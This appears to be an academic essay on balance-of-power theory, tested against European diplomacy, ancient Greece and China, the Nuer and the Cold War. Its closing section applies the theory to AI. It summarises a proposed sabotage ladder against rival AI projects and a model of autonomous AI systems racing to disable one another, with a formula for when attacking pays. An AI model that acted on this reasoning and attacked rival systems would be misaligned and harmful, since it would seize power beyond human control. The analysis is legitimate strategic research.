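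Both observations can be true, because the English School's case contains three claims that are easy to confuse. Rulers may have believed in the norm, thinking it wrong or foolish to upset the balance. They may have had to argue in its terms, whatever they believed, because no other reason would satisfy the people whose support they needed. And the norm may have changed outcomes, so that a province kept its ruler or a war was avoided when fear and greed alone would have led to a different result. A king could believe in the balance but be too poor to act on it, or despise the principle and still lose an argument about it.

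### Frustrated Napoleons

Butterfield and many others saw the eighteenth century as the great age of the balance of power. Sofka disagrees, calling the diplomats of the period "frustrated Napoleons". In his view, every major power wanted primacy, and any balance was an "unintended effect" of their failure to get it. He argues that if the norm had guided policy, governments would have accepted some common status quo and kept their own aims modest, and he finds that they did neither.

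Britain and France fought mainly over trade and colonies. Ministers on both sides held the mercantilist view that the world's wealth was fixed, so one country could gain only what another lost, and an equal share of the colonies would make neither secure. They came closest to a balance-of-power settlement with the peace of Aix-la-Chapelle in 1748, which mostly handed back what each had seized. People in both capitals despised it, and Parisians coined the phrase "stupid as the peace". Skirmishes in the Ohio Valley and the Caribbean began almost at once.

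In central Europe, Frederick II seized Silesia, one of the richest Habsburg provinces, in 1740. Kaunitz then brought Austria into alliance with France and Russia, and in the Seven Years' War he aimed to dismember Prussia as well as recover Silesia. The first partition of Poland, in 1772, is the textbook case of great powers compensating one another to preserve equilibrium. On Sofka's account, though, Catherine II of Russia would have preferred to control all of Poland. Her victories over the Ottomans had alarmed Frederick, who proposed dividing Polish land to draw her away from the Balkans. She settled for a share because she could not risk a war in central Europe while she was still fighting the Turks. She wrote "Who gains nothing, loses" in 1794, the year before the final partition of Poland.

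Sofka thinks financial limits held these rulers back. Their armies fought for pay, the tax system spared the nobility and clergy, and a long war could ruin a treasury. He cites an estimate that military spending, not counting interest on debt, averaged 67 per cent of British government spending in the years between 1689 and 1793 when Britain was fighting France. In his view, Napoleon had much the same aims as his predecessors and differed from them mainly because revolutionary France had conscription and a reformed tax system.

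This seriously weakens any idea that the great powers were content with what they had. It is weaker evidence against the English School, partly because Sofka looks for parity and an agreed status quo, and Vattel's definition required neither. A ruler may covet a neighbour's province and still refuse to let a third power dominate the continent. Sofka also calls very different ambitions "hegemonic". Austria's plan to break up Prussia was ruthless, but even if it had succeeded, Austria could hardly have dictated to Britain, France and Russia.

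Money also explains less than Sofka suggests. France entered the American war in 1778 despite Turgot's bleak account of its finances, so a shortage of funds did not reliably stop a government from fighting. Catherine did show restraint in 1772, but much of what she feared was resistance from Austria and Prussia. Opposing power limited her gains, as Waltz would expect, whether or not anyone involved accepted the norm Fénelon described. If Sofka is right about rulers' motives, his account of the eighteenth century is good evidence for the automatic theory.

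Sofka's evidence about motives consists largely of policy aims and remarks in letters, many of which he takes from other historians. That is reasonable in an article that covers a century, but not all the people he quotes could make policy. It was a merchant, for example, who remarked that British trade would improve only "by the total extinction" of French trade. Vaudreuil, the governor of New France, warned in 1716 that the English would seize Canada and then the rest of North America, and that Mexico might fall next. Sofka reads this as zero-sum thinking, but Vaudreuil added that such conquests would make England formidable in Europe, which is what a believer in the balance of power would worry about.

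Two other pieces of evidence fit Sofka's thesis badly. He describes Frederick's *Political Testament* of 1768 as "littered with balance of power language" but dismisses this as protestation. Yet Frederick wrote the testament as confidential advice for his successors, whom he had little reason to mislead. Sofka also treats the Anglo-French alliance of 1716–31 as an aberration, and explains it by the insecure succession in both countries. Jeremy Black, a historian on whom he relies heavily, saw in the same years an attempt at collective security to preserve the Utrecht settlement. The two explanations are compatible, since a government that badly needs peace at home has good reason to take a treaty seriously.

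### What "equilibrium" meant after 1815

In 1989 the American historian Paul Schroeder raised a different doubt, about what statesmen meant by the balance of power. He found that writers who appealed to the European equilibrium in published nineteenth-century diplomatic papers seldom wanted power to be evenly distributed. In the Prussian papers from the months before Austria's defeat at Solferino in 1859, the term nearly always stood for keeping existing treaties, for joint action by the great powers to prevent or limit a war, and for leaving Austria its position in northern Italy. In one volume of French documents from the time of the Balkan Wars, sixteen of the eighteen references concern the Balkans, and all of those amount to a wish to keep Bulgaria weak. Wight had already noticed how easily the phrase changed its meaning, but Schroeder drew a larger conclusion, that after 1815 new rules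 had replaced the competitive balance of the eighteenth century. Kronenbitter, in an essay on Gentz's writings, quotes Gentz's later description of the new order as one of "concert and political equilibrium". Schroeder's finding supports the English School's belief that shared rules mattered, but weakens its claim that the rule in question was the balance of power. It also means that we cannot measure how often ministers balanced by counting how often they wrote "equilibrium".

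### The phrase as a weapon

Andersen traces the history of the phrase "balance of power" by asking who used it, against whom, and with what effect. He does not try to measure the distribution of power or work out what rulers privately thought. He concludes that the concept shaped policy only through the arguments people made with it.

During the Seven Years' War, a pamphleteer invoked the balance of power against Prussia, whose growth had begun to look dangerous. Prussia's defenders could argue that it did not threaten the balance, or they could deny that a balance existed. Johann Heinrich Gottlob von Justi, who had taught the science of administration at Göttingen, denied it. In a 1758 book whose title describes the balance of Europe as a chimera, he argued that no power had ever acted on the principle. He held that rulers had gone to war out of interest or passion and had used the doctrine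 to win allies and hide their motives. He added that nobody could measure the power of states, because it depended so much on how well they were governed, and that a rule against growing too strong would punish a country for being well governed.

Justi's charge is close to Sofka's, but he was defending Frederick II, and his charge deserves the same suspicion that he directed at others. It is also odd evidence that the doctrine was empty, since nobody writes a whole book against a phrase that has no influence. In a 1744 pamphlet, written while he was ambassador at The Hague, Lord Chesterfield had shown how hard the doctrine was to escape. He called the balance an "Ideal Chimera" by which corrupt ministers fleeced the public, but later appealed to it himself as a reason for avoiding divisions in the German Empire.

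### Ochakov, 1791

The quarrel over Ochakov is the best of Andersen's episodes for testing these claims. Ochakov was an Ottoman fortress on the Black Sea that Russian troops captured in December 1788. Britain had allied with Prussia and the Dutch earlier that year. William Pitt, the British prime minister, wanted Russia to end its war with the Ottomans by giving back what it had taken, but Catherine insisted on keeping Ochakov. In March 1791 the British government decided on an ultimatum that would give her ten days to reply. If she refused, a British fleet would sail to the Baltic while 88,000 Prussian soldiers marched into Livonia, a Russian province. On 28 March Pitt asked Parliament to enlarge the navy, citing the danger to the balance of power.

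The opposition attacked this justification on several grounds. Its leader, Charles James Fox, said that ministers who appealed to the balance in this way wrapped themselves in mystery and explained nothing. If Russia endangered the balance, he argued, they should show how and say whom Catherine meant to attack. Charles Grey accepted the principle but denied that it applied. The following year he said that Britain had surely pursued it too far if it had travelled "as far as the banks of the Black Sea". He also argued that if Ochakov was essential to the balance, ministers had betrayed the balance by giving way. Edmund Burke objected that it was new to count the Ottoman Empire as part of the European balance at all. Philip Francis asked why an island should take the lead in defending a common cause when the continental states, which had more to fear, did not. He thought Britain had no right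 to use the rule "unless the rule be made general".

Francis had found the weak point in any norm that rests on shared expectations, since a state that upholds it alone is no better off than one left alone by a failed coalition. Pitt replied in 1792 that Britain had to check the growth of any power that endangered Britain or an ally. He conceded that the principle sometimes led to war, but thought it made wars of ambition rarer and less destructive. Citing Montesquieu, he also claimed that the powers of Europe had considered the Turks part of the balance since the sixteenth century.

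Andersen describes this as a defeat for the concept, which no longer had enough rhetorical force to justify an expensive intervention. He is right that the policy collapsed, but wrong to say that Parliament withheld the money. According to the editor's notes to *Political Memorandums, 1791*, a record kept by the Duke of Leeds, Pitt's foreign secretary, the government won by 97 to 34 in the Lords and 228 to 135 in the Commons. It won again in the Commons on 12 April (253 to 173) and 15 April (254 to 163), but by then it had already changed course. On 5 April the British diplomat in Berlin learned that both Houses had approved the naval increase. Two days later he received an order to hold back the ultimatum.

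The government abandoned its policy while it had a majority of ninety-three, so a lack of votes alone does not explain the retreat. William Grenville, who was about to take over foreign affairs, wrote privately on 16 April of the concessions that "what has happened here compels us to adopt", and feared that they would reveal Britain's weakness and encourage Catherine to ask for more. This is fairly direct evidence that the domestic quarrel changed British policy, but it does not show that the quarrel about the balance did so. Jarrett (2017), who worked from Foreign Office papers, gives several other causes, including disagreement between the allies, Britain's limited ability to project power on the continent, and a lack of public enthusiasm for such ventures. Fox's friends had also worked with the Russian ambassador in London, Semyon Vorontsov, to stir up opposition in the press.

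Jarrett's research also lets us compare what Pitt said with what he wanted. Britain bought most of its naval supplies through the Baltic, largely from Russia, and Pitt hoped Poland could become an alternative source and a strong member of his alliance. Prussia controlled the Vistula, Poland's main route to the sea. The Dniester ran only through Polish and Ottoman territory, but Catherine might gain control of it if she kept the Ochakov district. Russian gains would also give Prussia an excuse to demand the Polish cities of Danzig and Thorn. The compromise Britain took up in April supports this account of his motives. Russia would keep the district without fortifying or settling it, on condition that it did not gain command of the Dniester.

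Pitt could not easily say this in the Commons. The British envoy in Warsaw had written in cipher in 1789 that if Prussia learned of a scheme to bypass its hold on Polish trade, it would end any hope of sincere cooperation between Prussia and Poland. William Wyndham, a friend of Fox, complained that Pitt had asked the House to act for reasons that ministers said they could not then explain, and had offered only an "undefined balance of power". Pitt probably relied on the general principle partly because he could not publish the particular interest. But that interest was consistent with the norm, because a plan to preserve Poland, Sweden and the Ottoman Empire from Russia through a standing alliance that made no conquests was itself a policy of balancing.

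Catherine also appealed to the balance of Europe, declaring through Vorontsov that Russia had no intention of destroying it, and she protested against an attempt to dictate to an independent sovereign. She kept Ochakov, the alliance broke down, and two further partitions had ended the Polish state by 1795.

### The value of an insincere reason

Bull rejected the view, which Justi held, that pretexts prove a norm worthless. He argued that a state offering even a dishonest pretext concedes that it owes others an explanation, which has to appeal to rules they accept. Those rules are open to interpretation but cannot justify everything, so a state that has to find a justification has fewer choices than one that does not. Bull contrasted this with conquerors such as the Mongols, who explained their wars by a mandate from heaven that only they recognised. Their neighbours could not tell from this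 whom the Mongols would leave alone.

Suppose a king wants ten provinces and could take any of them by force. If he can find a respectable argument for annexing only four, and fears the consequences of acting without one, he will leave the other six alone even if he does not believe what his envoys say. If his lawyers can justify taking all ten, the need for a pretext protects none of them. Bull's claim therefore depends on how much the rule forbids and on whether anyone can reject a bad argument.

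The partition of Poland shows how little the norm may rule out. Frederick justified the partition as necessary to preserve the balance after Russia's gains, and no outside power came to Poland's defence. In 1773 France proposed an understanding with Britain against further Russian expansion. George III at first welcomed the idea, but his ministers turned it down. The partitioning powers could describe a division of spoils in the respectable language of the balance.

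At Ochakov, the need for a justification restrained Pitt's government. His opponents only had to persuade enough people that the balance, as Europeans generally understood it, did not extend to the Black Sea, not that he was lying. Catherine faced no assembly that could embarrass her ministers or question her taxes, so she risked nothing by giving her assurance about the balance. This complicates Bull's argument in a way he did not discuss. If governments answer to audiences of very different strength, a norm that works through public justification will most restrain governments with parliaments and a free press, which may be the ones trying to uphold it.

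### What the archives would have to show

The claim that rulers had to argue in terms of the balance is the best supported of the three. Treaty preambles are weak evidence for it, because clerks copy old formulas. Chesterfield's relapse and Justi's choice of target are better evidence, since both men would have preferred to do without the idea. A draft in which a chancery replaced a candid reason for war with the balance would be stronger still, as would an ambassador's report that a court had rejected one justification and asked for another. If ministers used the phrase only at home or only abroad, the pressure to invoke the balance came from only one audience.

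To tell whether rulers believed in the norm, historians need papers whose writers were not trying to persuade outsiders, such as cabinet minutes, diaries and advice to heirs. Even these need care, because the person who signed a document did not always write it. According to the editor of Leeds's memoranda, Pitt wrote many of the most important dispatches that Leeds and Grenville signed.

The Nootka Sound dispute of 1790 is close to a case of restraint by a government that had little to fear. Spain had seized British vessels on the north-western coast of America, and Pitt mobilised the fleet. The French National Assembly gave Spain no effective help, and the British and Dutch navies together outnumbered the Spanish. Spain's final offer fell short of the British ultimatum, so Pitt had grounds for war. Jarrett remarks that a minister who wanted to enlarge the empire at Spain's expense could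 not have wished for a better opportunity, but Pitt accepted the compromise. His restraint is hard to reconcile with Sofka's picture of British governments bent on colonial primacy. It is not yet evidence that he believed in the norm, because Jarrett thinks he wanted to concentrate on Russia. A private letter that gave the danger of weakening Spain too far as a reason for stopping would support the English School, while letters concerned only with expense and Russia would support Waltz.

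To show that the norm changed outcomes, historians need to judge what would have happened without it. For Ochakov, the letters and diaries of wavering members of Parliament might help. If they wrote that a Black Sea fortress posed no threat to Europe, then the content of the norm affected the result, even though it worked against Pitt, who had invoked it. If they wrote about taxes and trade with Russia instead, the debate about the balance had little effect on the result.

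Comparing many annexations would be more convincing than studying any single crisis. Sofka notes that predatory powers often struck when a succession was in dispute, as in Austria in 1740 and Bavaria in 1778. Bull's argument would lead us to expect this, because a disputed inheritance supplies a legal claim. A simpler explanation is that the dispute also leaves the victim divided. Two kinds of cases could help separate these explanations: those in which a neighbour was weak but no claim was available, and those in which a good claim existed against a strong neighbour. If rulers regularly left weak neighbours alone because they lacked a claim, and their papers show them looking for one, the need for a justification was a real restraint. Frederick and Catherine, whose reigns total eighty years, considered enough annexations to begin the comparison.

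## What other states-systems show about shared culture

Comparing European annexations could show whether rulers felt bound by a rule, but not whether the rule depended on a common culture, because Europe had both. Most of its rulers were Christians with similar ideas about law, and from the seventeenth century they also had a doctrine of the balance. Other states-systems combined culture and rules differently. The states of ancient China had a common culture but lost most of their restraint towards one another, while the main rivals of the Cold War shared several rules and little else. If Wight was right that a states-system needs some cultural unity, one might expect balances to last longer where the members have more of it.

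### Eight studies from outside modern Europe

Scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe, so European evidence cannot show that it holds anywhere else. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) therefore collects eight studies of other systems. They cover Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BC, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome (in two chapters), ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The studies span 2,800 years, with a gap of about a thousand years in the middle.

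The editors counted a system as balanced if it had two or more great powers. They defined hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, which makes it a matter of degree. They classed Rome's system as mainly hierarchical because Rome dominated most of it, though it never controlled the Parthians or the larger German tribes. An action counted as balancing only if it was meant to check the potential hegemon. If A is the strongest state and C joins A against B, C is not balancing, however much it fears B.

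They found that "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) concludes that the cases contradict any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance. Waltz had written that hegemony leads to balance, and has done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Daniel Nexon's blog post *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) explains the weak variant of the theory that he thought realists might salvage, in which states still face the pressures Waltz described, but we can no longer infer that the system as a whole will end up balanced.

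The eight studies are not a random sample, and several deal with systems famous for their conquerors, so we cannot use them to estimate how often hegemony occurs in general. Classifying a system by how it ended can also hide a long balance. The Chinese system ended in universal empire after more than three centuries without one, and the English School asks what sustained the balance during those centuries.

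The editors also draw from the English School the hypothesis that whether a system tends towards balance or hierarchy depends on the ideas in its common culture. This is more precise than the claim that a common culture supports a balance, because a culture may include the belief that one state ought to lead. David Kang's chapter on East Asia describes a stable order in which Korea and Vietnam acknowledged Ming China's superior rank. Kang attributes this stability partly to China's power and trade, and partly to ideas about Chinese identity. The editors add that people with a strong local identity resist foreign rule more fiercely, which makes empires harder to hold together. Differences between the members of a system may therefore contribute as much to a balance as what they have in common.

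### The Greek cities and Persia

The Greek cities had a common language, common gods and shared sanctuaries when Xerxes, king of Persia, invaded in 480 BC. The year before, delegates from the cities that meant to resist had agreed to suspend their own wars, including a bitter one between Athens and Aegina. But the monument the victors set up at Delphi names only thirty-one of the several hundred Greek communities. Thebes and Thessaly sided with Persia. Argos, which hated Sparta, stayed out. Gelon of Syracuse offered a large force on condition that he held command, and Corcyra manned sixty ships but kept them at a distance until it could see who was winning. According to the historian Herodotus, Greek cities under Persian rule supplied Xerxes with about 300 warships, and about 380 faced him at Salamis. His figures for the Persian side are probably too high, but Greeks certainly fought in large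 numbers on both sides.

A common identity therefore does not explain who joined the coalition, but it may have helped to hold the members together. In the winter after Salamis, the Persians offered Athens generous terms to change sides. Herodotus has the Athenians refuse, first because the Persians had burned their temples, and then because the Greeks were one people in blood, language, worship and customs. A few months later, when the Spartan army had still not marched, Athenian envoys threatened to accept the offer. In his account, a man from Tegea changed the Spartans' minds with a strategic argument of the kind Waltz makes, that their wall across the Isthmus of Corinth would be useless if Athens joined Persia.

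The Greeks' treatment of those who had sided with Persia is better evidence of a norm. The allies swore to punish any Greeks who had submitted to Persia without being forced to. More than fifty years later, in a speech in Thucydides, the Thebans were still arguing that their citizens were not to blame because a small clique had ruled the city at the time. Ancient historians composed such speeches themselves, but Thucydides evidently expected his readers to think that Thebes owed an explanation.

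Kaufman and colleagues infer from balance-of-power theory that strong states should be more likely to balance than weak ones, and states near the threat more likely than distant ones. Athens and Sparta, the strongest cities, resisted Persia. Thessaly lay directly in the Persian path but did not resist after the allies decided they could not hold the pass at Tempe and withdrew. Waltz's theory predicts a coalition, and one formed, but it was small and nearly broke up. Little, who wrote the chapter on Greece, set out to show the value of English School ideas and found that Waltz's logic also explained some of what happened. He treats the sea as important because it made it harder for Persia to expand into Greece.

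Their sense of common identity did little to restrain the Greeks once the danger had passed. Athens turned the alliance it led after the war into an empire. From 412 BC Sparta took Persian money to fight Athens, and in return recognised the king's claim to the Greek cities of Asia. In 386 BC a Persian king dictated peace terms to the whole of Greece.

The Greek case gives Wight's view mixed support. Common culture gave the Greeks a place to meet, oaths they took seriously and a way to shame deserters, much as he would have expected. But the Greeks also had to take Persia into account for well over a century, so Greeks and Persians together formed a states-system without cultural unity. Even that wider system had at least one rule. Herodotus relates that Sparta killed Persian heralds and later sent two men to Xerxes to die in atonement. Xerxes refused to kill them, saying he would not imitate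 the Spartans by breaking a law of all mankind. Whether or not he said it, a Greek author thought it natural for a Persian king to appeal to a rule that both peoples recognised.

### China before and after Qin's reforms

The states of ancient China had more in common than the Greeks and Persians did. Their nobles used related forms of one script, practised similar rites and at first acknowledged the Zhou kings as their superiors. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), Hui dates the beginning of their states-system to 656 BC, when Qi led an alliance against the southern state of Chu. While organising this alliance, Qi pioneered the use of envoys and of marked borders.

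For the next three centuries, events went much as Waltz would expect. Jin took over from Qi in checking Chu, and the two camps made peace in 546 BC when neither could subdue the other. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 BC, overextended itself and fell to its neighbour Yue. Wei attacked Zhao and then Han, and Qi defeated it both times. When Qi in turn grew too strong, an alliance crushed it in 284 BC. Waltz cited ancient China as evidence that states behave alike wherever they compete freely.

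By then Qin, a western state that had often been on the defensive, had grown far stronger. From 356 BC its rulers appointed officials by merit, gave land to registered men and taxed them heavily, conscripted soldiers, and extended the government's reach to individual households. By Hui's count, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving at least one great power in the three centuries before the reforms, and 51 of the 95 from then until 221 BC.

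Other states responded jointly to these 51 wars only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the other three beat Qin but not decisively. The idea of balancing was available, since contemporaries called the policy of uniting the weaker states against Qin *hezong*. But Qin's six main rivals also fought one another for territory, in 27 of the 95 wars. Until about 288 BC, Qi looked at least as dangerous as Qin. After 284 BC the threat from Qin was clear, but most of the states that might have met it were already badly weakened. By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory of the system. In Hui's judgement the other six together could no longer match it, although an alliance under a single commander drove its army back ten years later.

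Qin also attacked the trust on which alliances depend. In 341 BC its commander invited his opponent from Wei to peace talks and took him prisoner. In 312 BC its king promised Chu 600 *li* of land to abandon its alliance with Qi, then handed over only 6 after Chu did so. After its defeat in 247 BC, Qin bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the victorious commander wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him and the alliance dissolved. These tricks depended on some remaining good faith, since a general who expected treachery would not have come to the talks. Each success presumably made later promises between states less believable.

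The Chinese case damages Waltz's prediction more than the Greek case does. Qin's six rivals all wanted to survive, but Qin conquered them one at a time between 230 and 221 BC. A balance did not return when Qin's dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, because the Han dynasty soon rebuilt the empire. Waltz could still argue that his theory fits the earlier centuries, but he would need to explain why the same pressures later failed to produce a balance.

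The case also counts against any claim that a common culture is enough to preserve a balance. The Chinese states still shared a culture in the third century BC, but their rules of conduct had changed since the seventh. An early chronicle reports that the Duke of Song, fighting Chu in 638 BC, refused to attack until the enemy had crossed a river and formed its lines. He lost, and one of his own advisers criticised him for waiting, but he evidently thought a ruler should fight that way. Four centuries later, Qin killed defeated soldiers in large numbers so that its enemies could not recover. Some thinkers still taught that rulers should use force only for a righteous order, but military strategists had more influence.

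Butterfield could point out that this common culture contained an ideal of unity and no belief in balance for its own sake. When a king asked the philosopher Mencius how the world might find peace, Mencius answered that it would find peace when it was united under a ruler who took no pleasure in killing. People who think this regard a world of several independent states as a temporary misfortune.

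Hui finds that European rulers rarely broke diplomatic rules so openly without a decent excuse, and accepts that norms may partly explain the difference. She also offers a material explanation, which is that European governments relied for centuries on mercenaries, loans and the sale of offices. This made even their victories hard to exploit, and they needed beaten enemies as future allies. Like Sofka, she thinks Napoleon's France had shed many of these weaknesses, and it came close to dominating the continent. On this view, Europe may have gone so long without a conqueror like Qin mainly because no government was strong enough.

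### Order among the Nuer

Bull instead compared international society with peoples who had no government. The lecture notes *Class on Hedley Bull* summarise his view that anarchy is "not a single thing with a determinate set of consequences". The best-known of the peoples without government are the Nuer, cattle herders of what is now South Sudan. Masters (1964) compares them with modern states and quotes the anthropological description of their life as an "ordered anarchy" that rests on a balance between opposed groups.

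Among the Nuer, the balance depends on descent. Suppose villages 1 and 2 belong to one lineage and village 3 to another. If a man from village 1 kills a man from village 2, the two villages are enemies until someone arranges compensation in cattle. But if village 3 attacks village 2, village 1 comes to its help. A state has to guess whether others will join a coalition. Nuer villages have less need to guess, because everyone knows who is related to whom and what kinship requires. Kinship gives them the shared expectations that a coalition needs, but only if they accept the same account of their ancestry.

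Bull pointed out an important difference between stateless peoples and states. The anthropologists Meyer Fortes and E. E. Evans-Pritchard believed that a people without central authority needs a high degree of common culture, and that only a government can hold very different peoples together. Modern international society has neither a government nor that degree of common culture. Bull noted that the balance of power in his own day lacked the cultural basis that the European balance had in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

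States have some substitutes for a shared culture. There are few states, they can write down exactly what they have agreed, and they employ professional diplomats who learn one another's habits. Bull called this last element a diplomatic culture. He doubted that it had deep roots outside a small elite, and hoped that a wider cosmopolitan culture would grow to support it. He therefore thought common rules could work without a common civilisation, but was less confident that they could do so indefinitely.

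### Contact without common rules

Bull used the Mongols and the Spanish conquest of the Americas to show what relations look like without an international society. In 1246 the Great Khan Güyük replied to a letter from the Pope by ordering him to come with the kings of Europe and submit, which ruled out any agreement between equals. In 1532 the Inca ruler Atahualpa came to meet Francisco Pizarro at Cajamarca with largely unarmed attendants. The Spaniards seized him, collected a huge ransom in gold and silver, and killed him the following year.

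These encounters support Bull's view that contact alone does not create common rules, but they don't show that a balance is impossible between different cultures. After the Mongol empire broke up, the Golden Horde, the Mongol state in the western steppe, allied with the Mamluk sultans of Egypt against the Mongol rulers of Iran, who looked for allies among the Catholic kings of Europe. The khan Berke had become a Muslim, and this common faith helped to start the Horde's alliance with the Mamluks, but the alliance continued under some later khans who were not Muslims. Even the Mongols shared one rule with many of their neighbours, the safety of envoys, and they punished breaches savagely.

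In Mexico, the city of Tlaxcala joined Hernán Cortés against the Aztecs, with whom it shared a language and many gods. From the Tlaxcalans' point of view, this was sensible balancing against a power that surrounded them, but it also helped to destroy their own states-system. Kaufman and colleagues describe the general danger that a coalition against an old hegemon may clear the way for a new one. The Tlaxcalans could not have known what Spain would later do, and they shared no rule with Spain under which they could hold it to its promises.

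### The Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union came from partly related traditions, but each regarded the other's system of government as illegitimate. Bull observed that even when they described each other as outcasts, they did not break off diplomatic relations, deny each other's sovereignty, reject the idea of a common international law or split the United Nations into rival organisations. They later agreed on more specific rules, such as a 1972 agreement that forbade their warships to stage mock attacks on each other.

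Most of these rules were useful enough to survive as conventions. The hostage crisis in Iran is a harder test. In December 1979, after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, the Soviet Union voted with the rest of the Security Council to call for the hostages' release, although its own diplomats were not among them. This suggests a norm rather than a convention. But the norm had limits, since the Soviet Union vetoed sanctions against Iran the following month. The Soviet Union also had a selfish reason to want embassies to be safe, because it had its own all over the world.

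The Cold War balance lasted about forty-five years and ended when one side collapsed, without either conquering the other. This is good evidence that rivals can do without much common culture for a while. It is weaker evidence about what kept the balance going, since ancient China's rulers had no nuclear weapons to make them cautious.

### Culture, rules and expectations

The following table compares six of these cases. The two middle columns are rough judgements, and historians would argue about several of them.

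| System | Common culture | Rules limiting rivalry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek cities after 479 BC | Strong | Some | A series of hegemonies, then subjection to Macedon |
| China, 656–357 BC | Strong | Some | A balance for three centuries |
| China, 356–221 BC | Strong | Weak | Conquest by Qin |
| East Asia, 1300–1900 | Strong in places | Rules of rank | Long periods of Chinese primacy |
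| Europe, 1495–1815 | Strong | Fairly strong | No lasting conqueror |
| Cold War | Weak | Few but important | A balance for about forty-five years |

Common culture alone is a poor predictor of whether a balance of power lasts. It was strong in some systems where the balance lasted and in others where it failed, and there was little of it during the Cold War, when a balance also held. Common culture may make rules easier to agree on, but it can equally support an order in which one state leads.

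Shared expectations are enough to explain particular coalitions, such as those between Tlaxcala and Cortés or the Golden Horde and Egypt. But such coalitions do not restrain their own members after a victory, as Sparta discovered with Athens.

Longer-lasting balances are most closely associated with a few rules that rivals treat as binding, chiefly about envoys, promises and the treatment of the defeated. The comparison between the two periods in China is the most useful, because the culture stayed broadly the same while the rules weakened and the balance failed. But Qin's reforms came in the same period and could explain its victories even if the rules had not changed. Bull also held that rules survive only while no state is strong enough to ignore them, so the decline of restraint in China may have been a result of Qin's growing power as well as a cause.

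Europe raises the same problem. Its rules coincided with weak administrations, and new powers such as Russia kept entering the system from its edges. The historian Ludwig Dehio thought their entry had saved the balance. There are also very few cases that could help separate these causes. Chase-Dunn and Inoue (2017), in *Power and Size*, studied how power was distributed among states from 2700 BC onwards, but had only five whole interstate systems to compare over more than four thousand years. Those five were not fully independent either, since conquerors, traders and ideas moved between them.

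## Would stability among AI systems need common norms?

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect a multipolar future, in which several powerful AI systems, or groups of them, coexist and none dominates. Their disagreement about what would keep the peace resembles the one between Waltz and the English School.

"Multipolar AI" can refer to two different situations. In the first, governments and companies use AI against one another. If American and Chinese agencies use AI to break into each other's networks, any rule about such attacks would still be between two governments, with embassies and populations to protect. In the second, AI systems control computers and money, pursue their own goals without human direction, and deal with other systems that do the same, so a rule would have to bind the systems themselves. The history of states applies directly to the first situation but only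 by analogy to the second.

### Deterrence between states with AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known proposal for the first situation. It argues that a state with sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state, and would also endanger them if it lost control of the system. Its rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

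They describe sabotage as a ladder of escalating steps. Spies find out what a rival is building, and hackers or blackmailed insiders then covertly corrupt the training of its AI. If that fails, a state may openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build.

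Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this regime already exists and needs no long negotiations, since "all that is necessary is that states collectively recognize their strategic situation". That is close to an automatic theory. But they also write that nuclear deterrence "demanded deliberate maintenance", and they recommend a good deal of it for MAIM. Governments would explain to one another how they rank different acts of sabotage, admit inspectors, and build large data centres away from cities. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as Washington and Moscow agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. A stable standoff would therefore be contrived, in Bull's terms, even if the mutual threat behind it is fortuitous.

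A coalition against a hegemon needs this maintenance to get states to act together, but MAIM needs it to get them to hold back, because fear already produces more than enough resistance. State B can't stop a hegemon without C's help, but a single saboteur may be enough to stop an AI project, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect an attack if any rival finds the risk unacceptable. Suppose a laboratory is building a harmless medical system, and each of five foreign governments has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a bid for dominance. The probability that at least one of them makes this mistake and attacks is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

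Vattel's rule that a state must show both the means and the will to oppress would not help much. If superintelligence is dangerous in anyone's hands, intentions hardly matter, and under his formula, *p* × *h*, a very large harm justifies acting on a small probability. Governments would therefore need a common definition of a destabilising project. Hendrycks and colleagues see this and want inspections to distinguish such projects from data centres that only run consumer services. The definition could begin as a convention, with each side sparing the other's ordinary data centres to protect its own. It would become a norm if a government that bombed a permitted site owed an explanation even to governments it had not harmed.

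They also give conflicting advice on sabotage. They want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that every government knows of it and knows that the others know. But they also recommend attacks that are hard to distinguish from ordinary training failures. A government whose training run fails may retaliate for what was only a bug, or fail to notice a warning meant to deter it.

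A channel for governments to report incidents to one another could reduce this danger. It could work even between governments that share no values, as long as each has some reason to believe the other's reports.

A common definition of a destabilising project would be harder to sustain, because making a rule is only the first of the eight tasks Bull listed. Governments would also have to interpret the rule, enforce it and adapt it as AI changed.

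### When several AI systems could coexist

If AI systems act for themselves, the first of them might eliminate the rest before any balance could form. Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, model this as a race. System A appears first and prepares an attack that would permanently disable system B. B appears later and prepares a defence. A succeeds if

attack time < lag time + defence time,

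where the lag is how far B's development runs behind A's. Suppose A needs 30 days to prepare its attack, B is 15 days behind, and B needs 3 days to prepare its defence. B is ready on day 18 and survives. If B is instead 60 days behind and A needs only 6 days, A wins easily. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat these figures as averages with some random variation, the probability that only one system survives is about 0.3 per cent in the first case and almost 100 per cent in the second.

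Norms have no part in this race, but they may matter once A can choose whether to attack. Let *v* be the value to A of a successful attack, *f* the value of a failed one, and *n* the value of leaving B alone. If *p* is the probability of success, A does better to attack when

*p* > (*n* − *f*)/(*v* − *f*).

Suppose *v* is 100 and *n* is 20. If failure does A little harm, so that *f* is 10, A should attack whenever its chance of success exceeds 11 per cent. If *f* is −300, that chance must exceed 80 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that an attacker that fails might lose trade or face retaliation, and they expect leading systems to attack nearly always unless the penalty is substantial.

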